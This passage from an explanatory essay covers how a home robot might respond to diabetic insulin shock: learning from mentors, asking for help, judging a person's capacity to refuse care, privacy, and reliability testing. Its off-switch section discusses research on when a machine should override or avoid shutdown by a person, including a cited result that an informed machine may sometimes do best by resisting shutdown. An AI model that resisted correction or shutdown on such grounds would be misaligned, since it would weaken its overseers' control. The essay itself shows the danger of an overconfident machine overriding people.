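| Case | Glucose | Alertness | Proposed action | Distance to nearest matching answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 8 | Juice | No earlier answers | Asks; the mentor says juice |
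| 2 | 62 | 8 | Juice | 0.4 | Gives juice |
| 3 | 55 | 2 | Juice | 6.0 | Asks; the mentor says glucagon |
| 4 | 48 | 2 | Glucagon | 0.7 | Gives glucagon |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | Juice | 5.0 | Asks; the mentor says glucagon |

Case 5 shows why the robot's planned action has to match the action in a similar past case. Case 5 is very similar to case 3, so a robot that only checked whether the scene was familiar would have given juice. But the mentor had said to give glucagon in case 3, and in the nearest case where juice was the answer, the person was far more alert.

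The learner makes few mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the robot makes 40 mistakes and each adds at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, the total added risk is at most 0.4 percentage points. The algorithm uses a smaller distance limit for a longer series of decisions, so this total shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

### When each action changes the next situation

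The first model compares the robot with a mentor who starts from the robot's current situation, even if the robot caused it. If the robot wastes ten minutes and the woman starts convulsing, the mentor in the comparison also starts with her convulsing, although a good mentor would have given her juice earlier.

In an extension published in 2026, Plaut and colleagues start the robot and the mentor from the same situation and let each continue separately. The robot now has to earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe, and it cannot undo its errors. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm has a general guarantee of total shortfall R in the earlier problem, it loses at most (T + 1)R of reward over T decisions in the new one. If R is 0.002 over 1,000 decisions, the loss is at most about 2 points out of a possible 1,000. They believe this is the first proof that a learner can earn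 a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded world where errors may be permanent.

The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If each situation is described by n numbers, the bound on how often the algorithm asks for help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many decisions when n is one, and about four million times as many when n is ten. Describing a bedroom with a sick person in it takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

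The learner is slow in large part because it starts with no knowledge and has to ask about every kind of situation. Plaut and colleagues expect answers collected beforehand to help considerably. A household robot would have such answers, since its protocol already covers the usual cases.

### Recognising an unfamiliar case

The theory also requires the robot to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot look almost the same, but if the cancer risk jumped at 3 mm, the robot would be wrong to treat them as similar. The researchers reply that a better description would put the two spots far apart, and that the robot only needs to measure distances, not know the description.

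Many cases of insulin shock look alike but need different responses. Two women may be slumped at the same table with the same glucose reading, but only one can swallow safely. Suppose the robot's description puts them 0.1 apart, and copying the answer from one to the other adds 50 percentage points of risk. Then L, the limit on added risk per unit of distance, must be at least 5. To keep the added risk of a mistake below 0.1 percentage points, the robot could copy answers only between cases less than 0.0002 apart, so it would have to ask for help almost every time. Adding the result of a swallowing check to the description would put the two women further apart.

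A dangerous scene can also look ordinary. A man who naps on the sofa every afternoon looks much the same on the day he is in a coma. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar problem in a video game called CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand wall during training, so training doesn't distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. In these experiments, a simple rule to ask for help after working on a level for a while without solving it did better than sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations.

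A robot could use a similar rule and check on the man when his nap lasts longer than usual. But if he normally sleeps for 40 minutes, most of an hour might pass before the robot checks. A glucose sensor would give the robot a reason to check much earlier, at least for low blood sugar.

Other detectors monitor the robot's policy instead of the scene. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on a method that reads the internal state of a robot's neural network at each moment and predicts whether the current attempt will fail. Engineers set the alarm threshold by choosing how much risk to tolerate. Such a detector might detect that the robot is about to drop the glucagon spray. It would be less help with a man who can't swallow, because the robot could succeed in handing him juice that he might choke on.

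Even with a good detector, the robot will make some errors. Suppose 10% of severe episodes are unfamiliar, the detector misses one in ten of those, and the robot then chooses wrongly half the time. The robot would choose wrongly in one of every 200 severe episodes, or about 12 times a year at the higher estimate of 2,400 episodes a year across the imagined fleet.

### When the mentor is the patient

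For most questions at home, the robot's obvious mentor is its owner, who knows where the cups go and which visitors to let in. But during insulin shock she may be unconscious and unable to answer.

A confused answer may be worse than no answer. If the owner mumbles that she is fine, the algorithm stores "leave her alone" as the right action for a confused woman with a blood sugar of 50 mg/dL, then copies it in similar cases. The theorems allow an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the robot will match her performance. The robot should stop treating the owner as its mentor on medical questions once she fails a simple check, such as saying what day it is. It should also delete any medical answers she gave shortly before failing.

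How to act when no mentor is available is an open problem in the theory too. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can decline any gamble it doesn't understand, because it can always fall back on a safe action such as doing nothing. A robot beside an unconscious woman has no such safe action, because she gets worse while it does nothing. Its nearest equivalent is the first-aid protocol, which is much safer than doing nothing but can still fail.

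### While the robot waits

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the robot gets an answer before it acts, and the situation doesn't change while it waits. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) made the same simplification earlier. In that paper, a program moving around a small grid pauses in unfamiliar surroundings and asks a "parent" to choose between two actions. The parent can also reply "either" or "neither". In the experiments, the parent was itself a program that always gave perfect feedback, and they didn't test an emergency like insulin shock, in which a person's blood glucose can keep falling while the robot waits.

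As with a finger-prick test, the robot should delay treatment to wait for an answer only if the answer could improve the treatment enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. Often it can ask and act at the same time. If an unresponsive woman uses insulin, the robot can start preparing a glucagon injection while it describes her to the emergency dispatcher, who can stop the robot before it presses the plunger if there is a good reason to.

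The robot should attach a default action and a deadline to each question. A robot that says "I will give her the glucagon in 20 seconds unless you tell me not to" will still treat the patient if the line goes dead. For a dangerous action, the default must be not to act. If the robot asks "Should I give her insulin?", it must wait until a doctor says yes, however long that takes.

The robot should also call relatives all at once, and it shouldn't delay the emergency call while waiting for them to answer. Suppose it has three relatives to try, each of whom answers within a minute 60% of the time. Calling all three at once instead of one at a time raises the chance of reaching somebody in the first minute from 60% to 94%, if their chances of answering are independent. The real figure would be lower at three in the morning, when they are probably all asleep.

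### Asking on a calm day

The owner can answer many of the robot's questions while she is well. The robot can ask where she keeps the glucagon, who has a key, and how she usually behaves when her blood sugar is low. If she tends to go silent and tidy the same shelf repeatedly, knowing that is more useful to the robot than a general list of symptoms. The robot should also ask about her wishes for treatment in the same conversation, although these raise the issue of consent.

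A doctor can answer medical questions in advance for every robot of the same model. The earlier protocol example had 72 possible situations, which a doctor could go through in six hours at five minutes each. The algorithm would then start with 72 stored answers instead of none, and the robot would have to ask only about cases far from all of them.

The robot may not know which questions to ask. Temming's *A new AI training program helps robots own their ignorance* describes a way to find some gaps in its knowledge before anything goes wrong. Ramya Ramakrishnan of MIT and her colleagues had a program train in a simple simulation, then watch a human character in a more realistic one. When the human did something unexpected, such as stopping at a crossing despite having the right of way, the program looked for something new in the scene, such as a siren. It then deferred to people in scenes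 with that feature.

A household robot could learn from a daughter's visits in the same way. If she always checks her father's left hand before giving him a glass, the robot can ask why. She might explain that he has had trouble gripping and swallowing since a stroke. The researchers tested the method only in virtual worlds. It works only if the person's behaviour reveals what the robot doesn't know.

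Answers also go out of date when a neighbour moves away or a spray expires, so the robot should repeat its questions regularly and make a practice call to each relative. It shouldn't practise on the emergency number, so the manufacturer would have to arrange with ambulance services how dispatchers will handle a call from a robot.

### Who can answer

The people a robot might reach during an emergency differ in what they know and what they can do.

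| Mentor | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatcher | Can send an ambulance and guide first aid | Knows nothing about the person or the robot | Every unresponsive person |
| Relative by video | Knows how the person normally behaves | May not answer, or may panic | "Is this normal for him?" |
| Remote operator | Can move the robot's arms | May have no medical training | A stuck drawer or a difficult grip |
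| Doctor or nurse | Can judge unusual cases | Often slow to reach | Exceptions to the protocol |

Calling relatives is closest to what companies now sell. Knutsson (2026), in *AI robot for seniors can alert family after a call for help*, describes Doova, a home robot from Tuya Smart that rolls to an older person who calls for help and connects the family by live video. Fox News files the article partly under sponsored content, so it is weak evidence of how well the robot works. Knutsson also notes that important privacy questions remain unanswered. A camera that lets a daughter see her unconscious father could also let her, or a stranger, watch him at other times.

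A remote operator would have to be free when the call came. With the earlier alarm, the imagined fleet of ten thousand homes would produce about 4,830 alarms a year, most of them false. If alarms arrive at random and each occupies an operator for half an hour, a single operator on duty would already be busy for about 22% of calls. Two operators would reduce this to 3% and three to 0.3%. Covering the fleet therefore looks affordable, unless many homes need help at once, as in a heatwave or a power cut.

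The robot could ask another AI model for help at any hour. In *EqC* (2026), a robot learning to fold clothes raises an alarm when it gets into difficulty, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra takes over. The agent first practised the whole task on the real robot, then taking over from half-finished folds. The robot later learned from the agent's recoveries. This was a proof of concept, and its failures left clothes crumpled, which is far less serious than a failure in a medical emergency.

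For a rescue, the agent could practise taking over beside a dummy. But a second model is useful as a mentor only if it has information the first one lacks. If both were trained on similar text and use the same camera, they may miss the same drooping face. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a program must learn when to hand over control to an expert it never interacts with during training. A robot calling a dispatcher for the first time would face the same difficulty.

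### When people trust the robot too much

The mentor model assumes that the mentor sees the true situation, but a dispatcher on the phone knows only what the robot reports. If the robot says that the woman is asleep when she is in a coma, the dispatcher may give advice suited to a sleeping woman. The robot should therefore report its evidence along with its conclusion. If it says, "Her sensor reads 44, she has not answered for two minutes, and I have not checked her breathing," the dispatcher can notice that her breathing still needs to be checked.

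However, people may not look for mistakes. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues let participants see how a robot behaved in an ordinary task, then filled the building with artificial smoke, set off the fire alarm and watched whether people followed the robot. People tended to follow the robot even if it had made mistakes earlier, according to *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research.

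Only errors during the emergency discouraged people from following the robot, and some still followed it then. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that some went towards a dark room blocked by furniture instead of an exit. The researchers caution that participants may have realised there was no fire, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. Some were young students, who may trust machines more than an elderly neighbour would.

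Later work suggests that the effect depends on who else is present. In a simulated emergency in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants could follow either the robot or groups of people running to another exit, and most followed the people. A lone neighbour might therefore obey a robot even when it is wrong. If three relatives are present and all assume that the man is drunk, they might ignore the robot even though it is right.

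Suppose the robot misjudges the cause in 5% of emergencies. If a neighbour examines the man herself and catches 80% of those errors, the mistake goes uncorrected in 1% of emergencies. If she trusts the robot and catches only 20%, that rises to 4%. The robot can encourage her to examine him herself by making a request such as "Please see whether he can lift both arms" before it tells her what it thinks is wrong.

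*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust and legal liability as reasons for a robot to keep out of people's way during an evacuation rather than lead them. That makes sense in a crowded corridor, where most people can find the exit without a robot, but a man alone in a coma needs the robot to act. Once a capable neighbour arrives, the robot can hand her the glucagon, keep the dispatcher on the line and move back from the bed.

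## When the person refuses help

A person with low blood sugar may push away the juice a robot offers, because low blood sugar can make people irritable or aggressive. *Hypoglycaemic unawareness* (Hartill, Gillis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed five studies of people living with someone whose blood sugar drops without warning. Several relatives had faced verbal abuse, and some people with diabetes recalled physically fighting off those who tried to help. In one study, 6 of 24 relatives had been too frightened to give a glucagon injection.

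A refusal is even harder for a robot to handle, because the woman who refuses is usually also the person who gives it orders.

### What she says and what she wants

Suppose the woman's glucose is 45 mg/dL and she tells the robot to leave her alone. Four things that normally agree may now conflict.

| Notion | In her case | How the robot could know |
|---|---|---|
| What she says now | "Leave me alone" | It hears her |
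| What she said earlier | "If I'm low and I argue, keep offering juice and ring my daughter" | It stored the instruction in March |
| What she would want if clear-headed | To drink the juice, without the neighbours seeing her like this | It infers this from her past choices |
| What is good for her | Sugar within minutes | It follows the protocol |

Under American and English law, whether a person's refusal of help is binding depends on whether she is able to make the decision. A robot that used this test would not have to obey every refusal and leave her to get worse, or override every choice that is bad for her health, such as smoking.

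### Decision-making capacity

Decision-making capacity is a person's ability, at a given moment, to understand and weigh a choice about their own care. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues, 2025), a guide for American ambulance services, divides it into four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning about it, and expressing a clear and consistent choice. In England and Wales, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people lack capacity for a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision.

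The woman at 45 mg/dL can express a choice, since she has just done so. The robot could test the other abilities by asking what is happening to her and what could happen if she doesn't drink the juice. If she replies that the shop is closed, she probably doesn't understand the choice. The robot should use short, simple sentences, because under the Act a person who can follow a suitably simple explanation counts as able to understand.

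A low glucose reading alone doesn't show that a person lacks capacity. Under section 2 of the Act, nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely from a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about it. Some people at 50 mg/dL can still explain why they are about to eat a biscuit. The same section recognizes that a loss of capacity can be temporary, and it requires a lack of capacity to be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

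A person with capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment. In an emergency, helpers may treat a person without her consent if she lacks capacity. American courts trace this exception to a 1914 ruling about unconscious patients who need an operation before anyone can ask them. When a crew is still unsure after consulting a doctor, McNeilly and colleagues advise doing what seems best for the patient and recording the reasons. Age UK's *one minute guide to the mental capacity act 2005* explains that in England and Wales, anything done for someone without capacity must be in their best interests.

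Trained people also find these judgements hard. In one study that McNeilly and colleagues cite, 32% of refusals had no record of the patient's capacity or of conditions that could have impaired it. The British paramedics in *Paramedics' perceptions of the care they provide to people who self-harm* knew the law, but many lacked confidence in applying it. A robot could at least record every question and answer. But McNeilly and colleagues leave it to medical professionals to decide whether a patient lacks capacity, so the robot's questions can only be a screening test. The robot should read the answers to the dispatcher.

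### Instructions given in advance

The woman's instruction from March seems to avoid the problem, because she gave it when she could think clearly. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders to release him.

However, McNeilly and colleagues write that patients with capacity may override their own advance directive at any time. The March instruction to ring her daughter still applies if the woman is confused tonight, but not if she is clear-headed and no longer wants the robot to call. The robot therefore has to judge her capacity before it knows which of her two orders to follow, even though the instruction seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

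She can make this easier by including the test in the instruction. She could say, "If my reading is below 54 and I can't tell you what day it is and why you're offering me juice, ignore me when I say no." She should also specify what the robot may do, because permission to keep offering juice doesn't include permission to hold her arms.

A person's gratitude afterwards is weak evidence that it was right to override their refusal. *It's really about something!* describes hospital staff who sometimes put breathing masks on patients who resisted. Patients often thanked them later, which left the staff unsure when to override a refusal. A woman who has recovered from insulin shock may not remember refusing help. The robot should still tell her what it did and ask whether she wants to change the instruction, now that she knows what it means in practice.

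A do-not-resuscitate order applies when a person's heart has stopped, so it is no reason to withhold juice or glucagon. McNeilly and colleagues note that emergency crews can often set aside an advance directive after a suicide attempt. An insulin overdose can be deliberate, so a robot that finds several empty pens should report them to the dispatcher and let a person decide what they mean.

### When obeying stops being the best policy

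Researchers have studied a more general version of this problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Its incentive to let her decide is:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's value to her, and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. The first term is the average result when she decides. The second is the best the robot can do alone, by acting or by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she always chooses what is best for her. Her refusal would then mean the plan was bad, so the robot would lose nothing by stopping.

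The case for deferring to the woman weakens as her decisions become less reliable. Suppose the robot is 80% confident that it should ring her daughter. The call gains 10 points if it is needed and loses 10 if it isn't, so calling without asking gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points on average. If the robot lets the woman decide, and she is right with probability r, the average gain is 0.8 × 10r − 0.2 × 10(1 − r), or 10r − 2.

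| How often she is right | Result if she decides | Result if the robot calls anyway | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 90% | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 3 | 6 | −3 |

When the stakes are equal either way, the robot should let the person decide as long as she is right more often than it is. If a needed call were worth 100 points instead of 10, she would have to be right about 98% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the child an off switch.

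This reasoning is dangerous if the robot applies it to its own judgement. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the robot 99% confident that a woman needs help when the true chance is 50%. The robot calculates that calling for help gains 9.8 points on average, while letting her decide gains only 8.9 if she is right 90% of the time, so it overrides her. In reality, calling gains nothing on average and letting her decide gains 4. The more the robot overestimates the chance that she needs help, the less likely it is to defer to her, even though she is the only person who could correct its mistake.

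The robot also has to estimate r, and it could easily treat the refusal itself as a sign of confusion. If it did, no refusal could change its plan. To avoid this, it needs evidence of her capacity that doesn't depend on whether she agrees, such as her answer when asked what day it is.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns what a person values from a series of orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best one. If the person makes mistakes, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. This result assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the person might care about. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some things that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included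 everything that mattered, plus some irrelevant things, still did better than one that always obeyed.

A robot that considered glucose and the risk of a fall, but not embarrassment, would treat "don't fetch the neighbour" as a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest a way to notice such gaps. The robot obeys its first few orders regardless, and checks how often its own model would have led it to act differently. If this happens often, it keeps obeying. A household robot could run this check on calm days. Overall, they advise robots to err on the side of obedience for now.

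That advice needs an exception for insulin shock, because Milli and colleagues assume the person's reliability stays the same. A woman's orders may be sensible for 2,900 days and then become little better than chance within 20 minutes. A robot that relied on her record would trust her latest order completely, so it has to judge her reliability from her current condition.

The robot may have information she lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that even when the person is rational, a helpful machine with private information can sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. The robot can narrow the gap by telling her that her sensor reads 45. In their model, better communication never lowers the best achievable average result, but a limited amount can make the machine defer less.

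Engineers can avoid much of this conflict by treating the robot's arms and its phone separately. The woman should always be able to stop the arms, however confused she is, because the robot can still help in other ways if she stops them by mistake. The stop button doesn't have to cancel a call to her daughter. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes a chain of command through which a user can override a robot's objection. For medical orders, the power to override could pass to the daughter or the dispatcher when the woman fails the check.

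### Four refusals

The table applies these ideas to four people who refuse help. It assumes that each of them is awake and can swallow.

| Case | Persuading | Offering sugar | Calling someone | Physical force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confused woman at 45 mg/dL | Briefly, in simple words | Yes, repeatedly | Daughter at once, then the emergency number | No |
| A clear-headed woman whose faulty sensor reads 45 | Ask for a finger-prick test | Once, then leave it within reach | Only if she agrees or her answers change | No |
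| A clear-headed man who refuses an ambulance | Explain the risk once | As the protocol requires | A relative, if he agrees | No |
| An unknown visitor who seems confused | Ask about diabetes and explain the offer | Yes | The host, then the emergency number | No |

At 45 mg/dL, the woman can't say what day it is, so her refusal carries little weight. Her relatives would probably urge her to test her glucose, then urge her to eat, and finally feed her, as the families in *Everyday Living with Diabetes Described by Family Members* did. The robot can do all of this except feed her, because it is banned from putting food in anyone's mouth. It might put the glass in her hand, say "Drink this, please," and wait. A long argument would waste time while her glucose may still be falling. The robot rings her daughter at the first refusal, because the woman may listen to a familiar voice. If the woman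 hasn't drunk anything after three minutes, the robot calls the emergency number, as the earlier protocol requires.

Glucagon is the next step for someone who won't drink. If she says no but sits still, the robot can give her the glucagon spray, provided the instruction she gave in March allows it. If she turns her head away or pushes the gripper, the robot should stop.

This woman's glucose is 110, but her sensor reads low because she has been sleeping on it, and she is annoyed that a robot has woken her. Her reading and her words are identical to those of the woman in insulin shock, so the robot needs the check to tell the two apart. In the earlier example, a sensible answer lowered the probability of insulin shock after an alarm from 24% to 6%. The robot should ask for a finger-prick test, leave the juice on the bedside table and go. It should come back within a few minutes, because 20%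 of people in insulin shock passed the imagined check.

Being too insistent has a downside even when nothing is wrong. For *Experiences of Family Members Supporting Adults With Type 1 Diabetes*, Hellman, Aho and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 relatives in Sweden, who had learned that giving more help than the situation required could cause irritation and conflict.

Suppose a man was confused with a blood glucose of 45 mg/dL, drank his juice, and is now at 98. He knows the date, can describe what happened, and doesn't want to go to hospital. McNeilly and colleagues discuss this situation and say that once treatment restores a patient's capacity, even temporarily, the ambulance crew must respect a refusal. If he loses capacity again in their presence, they can assume his consent and resume treatment.

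A person who refuses help can only weigh the risk if he knows about it. If he takes a sulfonylurea, his blood sugar may fall again hours later, and NAEMSP's *Can you leave them be?*, a review for ambulance services, reports a strong recommendation to admit such patients to hospital. The robot should tell him this, ask him to repeat it in his own words, and then accept his decision. While he is still able to agree, it can also ask him to let it check on him every 15 minutes and call an ambulance if he stops making sense.

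Many people would want a robot to behave this way. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), care-home residents, relatives and staff considered a resident who refuses to attend therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the person first, but all agreed that it should accept a refusal in the end. They were less willing to put autonomy first when someone's safety was at stake.

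**The unknown visitor.** A man on the sofa is sweating and slurring his words, and he waves the robot away. The robot has no glucose reading, medical history or advance instructions for him, and he never agreed to have a robot look after him. He may be drunk. The robot can say what it is, ask whether he has diabetes and offer juice, which is worth giving even if low blood sugar is unlikely. It should fetch its owner, who may know him. If he can't answer simple questions and nobody can explain his condition, it should call the emergency number. If the visitor is a child, such as the owner's grandchild, American law generally requires a parent's consent, but McNeilly and colleagues say that looking for a parent must not compromise care.

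### Why the robot should not use force

Human crews sometimes restrain a patient who lacks capacity, and McNeilly and colleagues say that whoever does so is responsible for avoiding further injury. The best argument for letting a robot hold the woman at 45 mg/dL still is that force could get glucagon into her several minutes sooner, and she might fall or have a seizure during the delay.

The argument against using force is stronger. In the earlier example, an alarm followed by a wrong answer made insulin shock 84% likely. If the robot used force on that evidence, 16 of every 100 people it held down would not be in insulin shock. It might also injure someone who fought back, as some people with low blood sugar do. Force gains little time, because a person who becomes unresponsive no longer resists, and the robot can then give glucagon at once. Trained people should decide whether to restrain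 someone who is still responsive.

Public opinion is also against forced medication. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, asked 524 people in Portugal and Brazil to judge a human or robot nurse whose patient refused medication. Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal than to override it, although they rated the nurse who respected it as less competent and trustworthy. Soares and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Laakasuo's group, in which people judged forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. Neither group tested insulin shock, which may itself cause the person to refuse.

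The robot can decline a request without using force. If the confused woman asks for her car keys or her insulin pen, it can choose not to fetch them.

### Does it matter who owns the robot?

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked the public about a similar conflict. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses. One question was about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who orders her care robot to bring her a drink even though her doctor has told her to stop drinking. Another was about Jack, who is severely obese, has had a stroke and wants junk food.

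More than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else did. Yet when the pollsters asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split. One respondent proposed that the robot should refuse once or twice and then obey.

An online poll of people interested in robot ethics can't show what the wider public thinks, and Emma's situation differs from insulin shock. She can reconsider her drink tomorrow, and her doctor's advice doesn't show that she lacks the capacity to decide. A robot that refuses twice and then obeys might suit Emma, but it would be terrible for the woman at 45 mg/dL, who is less able to decide each time she repeats herself.

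Owning the robot shouldn't determine who decides whether a capable adult may refuse an ambulance, though it could reasonably determine who pays for repairs or chooses the robot's voice. If owners could make that decision, a daughter who bought the robot for her father could overrule him in his own home. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, quotes a warning against families who force a robot on a capable patient to save themselves work.

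An owner's well-meant rules can also be dangerous. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz imagine a care-home resident who brings sugary food into the common room against the wishes of family and medical staff. If a family told a robot to keep sweet things away from a man with diabetes, the robot might withhold the juice he needed when his blood sugar dropped too low.

### Monitoring and privacy

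The robot has to know how the person normally speaks and behaves to tell a confused refusal from a clear-headed one, so it has to watch and listen on ordinary days. Arnold and Scheutz raise the problems of surveillance that people don't notice and of how a robot should handle what people tell it in confidence. In their example, a resident wants to discuss a private health matter with the robot because he feels his family and doctors don't listen. They suggest the robot should be honest about the limits of its confidentiality, even if this disappoints him.

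At the simpler estimate of one severe episode every eight years, a robot that recorded constantly would collect about 70,000 hours of video of the person's private life for each episode. If it recorded only for the half hour after each glucose alarm, it would collect about 15 minutes of video a year at the alarm rates given earlier.

The second arrangement protects privacy far better, but it would miss a stroke, a fall, or low blood sugar when the sensor has come off. As a compromise, the robot could analyse camera images as they arrive and delete them within minutes unless something looks wrong. Respess and colleagues want the language model in a care robot to run offline in the home, with encrypted data. That would suit everyday monitoring, but the robot still needs an outside connection for emergencies. It could send the dispatcher the person's glucose reading and answers without sending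 video of the bedroom.

The people affected should choose between these arrangements. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) named data protection and confidentiality as major concerns. One recommended robots that help patients in bed, as long as the patient consents, or a relative does if the patient has dementia. A woman who has had three severe lows this year may accept a camera in her bedroom, while a man who has had none in 20 years may allow only the glucose sensor. He should be able to choose that without losing the robot's other help, and to change his mind after a bad night. Guests haven't agreed to any recording, so the robot should tell them when its camera is on.

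## Testing a response to an event that is almost never seen

A company that wants to sell a household robot as a rescuer has to show that it responds correctly to insulin shock, which most of its test homes will not see in a given year. Suppose the robot has dealt with n real episodes without a failure, and its reliability, the chance that it handles one episode correctly, is r. It would get through all n with probability rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least r with 95% confidence, the company needs so many episodes that a less reliable robot would have had at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

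rⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(r)

The table uses the simpler estimate of 0.124 episodes per person per year and the imagined fleet of ten thousand homes.

| Reliability to show | Episodes without a failure | Robot-years needed | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 230 | 9 days |
| 99% | 299 | 2,400 | 3 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 24,000 | 2.4 years |

If the robot failed once, the company would need 473 episodes in total, instead of 299, to claim 99% reliability. Even a robot that is 99.9% reliable has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 episodes. At 99% reliability, the fleet would still mishandle about 12 episodes a year.

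The fleet could collect 299 episodes in three months, but only after ten thousand households had bought an unproven robot. The company could start with people who had a severe episode in the past year. They have episodes nearly four times as often, so collecting 299 would take about 650 robot-years. With 100 such homes, that would still take six and a half years.

Drug makers face the same shortage. A manufacturer-sponsored study of nasal glucagon in everyday life, conducted in the United States and Canada in 2014 and 2015, collected 157 usable episodes in adults. Only 12 were severe, and one person had six of them. In all 12, the patient recovered within 15 minutes, but 12 successes out of 12 support a reliability of only about 78%, even if the episodes were independent.

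### What the count assumes

The formula assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble those the robot will meet later. Suppose 299 episodes came from 100 homes, and how the drawer opened in each home determined whether the robot succeeded there. The company would then have only 100 independent results, which support a reliability of 97%.

The robot also has to stay the same throughout the count, because a software update can introduce a new fault. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after each update. With an update every three months, the fleet would see about 310 episodes between updates, enough to support a claim of 99% reliability but not 99.9%. The company might argue that a change to the vacuuming program can't affect a rescue, but it would have to show that the two share no software that could affect the rescue.

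A robot could succeed in 99% of episodes on average and still fail every time someone collapses in the bath, if one episode in 100 happens there. Proving a 99% success rate separately in each of the 72 situations from the earlier protocol example would take 21,528 episodes without a failure, or more than 17 years for the fleet.

A doctor should also judge each response by what the robot did, including whether it checked that the person could swallow, because people sometimes recover after the wrong treatment.

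Evidence about false alarms is much easier to collect. To show that the robot raises one on fewer than 0.1% of days, the company needs 2,995 quiet days without a false alarm, and the fleet accumulates that many in about seven hours. A full year would be a fairer test, because people behave differently at Christmas and in a heatwave. But a robot that never raised an alarm would pass this test, so the company still needs evidence about emergencies.

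### Staged emergencies

The company can stage the emergencies. The robot can give a dose of glucagon to a mannequin, and an actor can slur his words, argue and push away the juice. The actor's blood sugar is normal, so the engineers have to send the robot a false sensor reading. If a drill takes 20 minutes, including putting everything back, 299 drills take about 100 hours and 2,995 take about 1,000.

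Drills can measure how often the robot finds the spray, follows the steps in order, puts the nozzle in the nostril and places the call in time, but not how a patient's body will respond to the drug. A mannequin also doesn't thrash about as a person having a seizure might. Kojima and colleagues found that much research remains to be done on physical contact between people and robots powered by foundation models, so the company can't rely on published work to cover what the drills leave out.

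A drill that begins with the order "treat this patient" doesn't test whether the robot notices that something is wrong, the step at which foundation models did worst. Some drills should therefore start without warning, while the robot is doing a chore such as unloading the dishwasher. The company should also mix in harmless scenes, such as an actor taking a nap. The robot might learn to associate emergencies with mannequins and test rooms, so some drills should take place in ordinary homes, with the owners' consent.

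In homes where a capable relative already helps, the company can run the robot in "shadow mode", in which the relative acts and the robot records what it would have done. A doctor can then check whether its choices were right. This tests the robot's recognition and judgement in real emergencies at little risk, but it doesn't test the robot's grip.

### How well people do in the same drills

An imperfect robot can still be worth having, but the company needs a standard to compare it with. Researchers have already tested human helpers in similar drills, and many of the helpers did badly.

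Valentine, Newswanger and colleagues (2019), in *Human Factors Usability and Validation Studies of a Glucagon Autoinjector*, tested a prefilled pen that injects glucagon when the helper presses it against the skin. They laid a mannequin on the floor, put the drug in a bag beside it and played restaurant noise. Sixteen people each attempted one rescue with the pen and one with the older kit, which requires mixing. Half had experience with the older kits. Brief training was given to half of the experienced participants and half of the inexperienced ones.

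| Result | Pen | Older kit |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the full dose correctly | 14 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Average time from entering the room | 48 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Errors per step | 3.6% | 20.1% |

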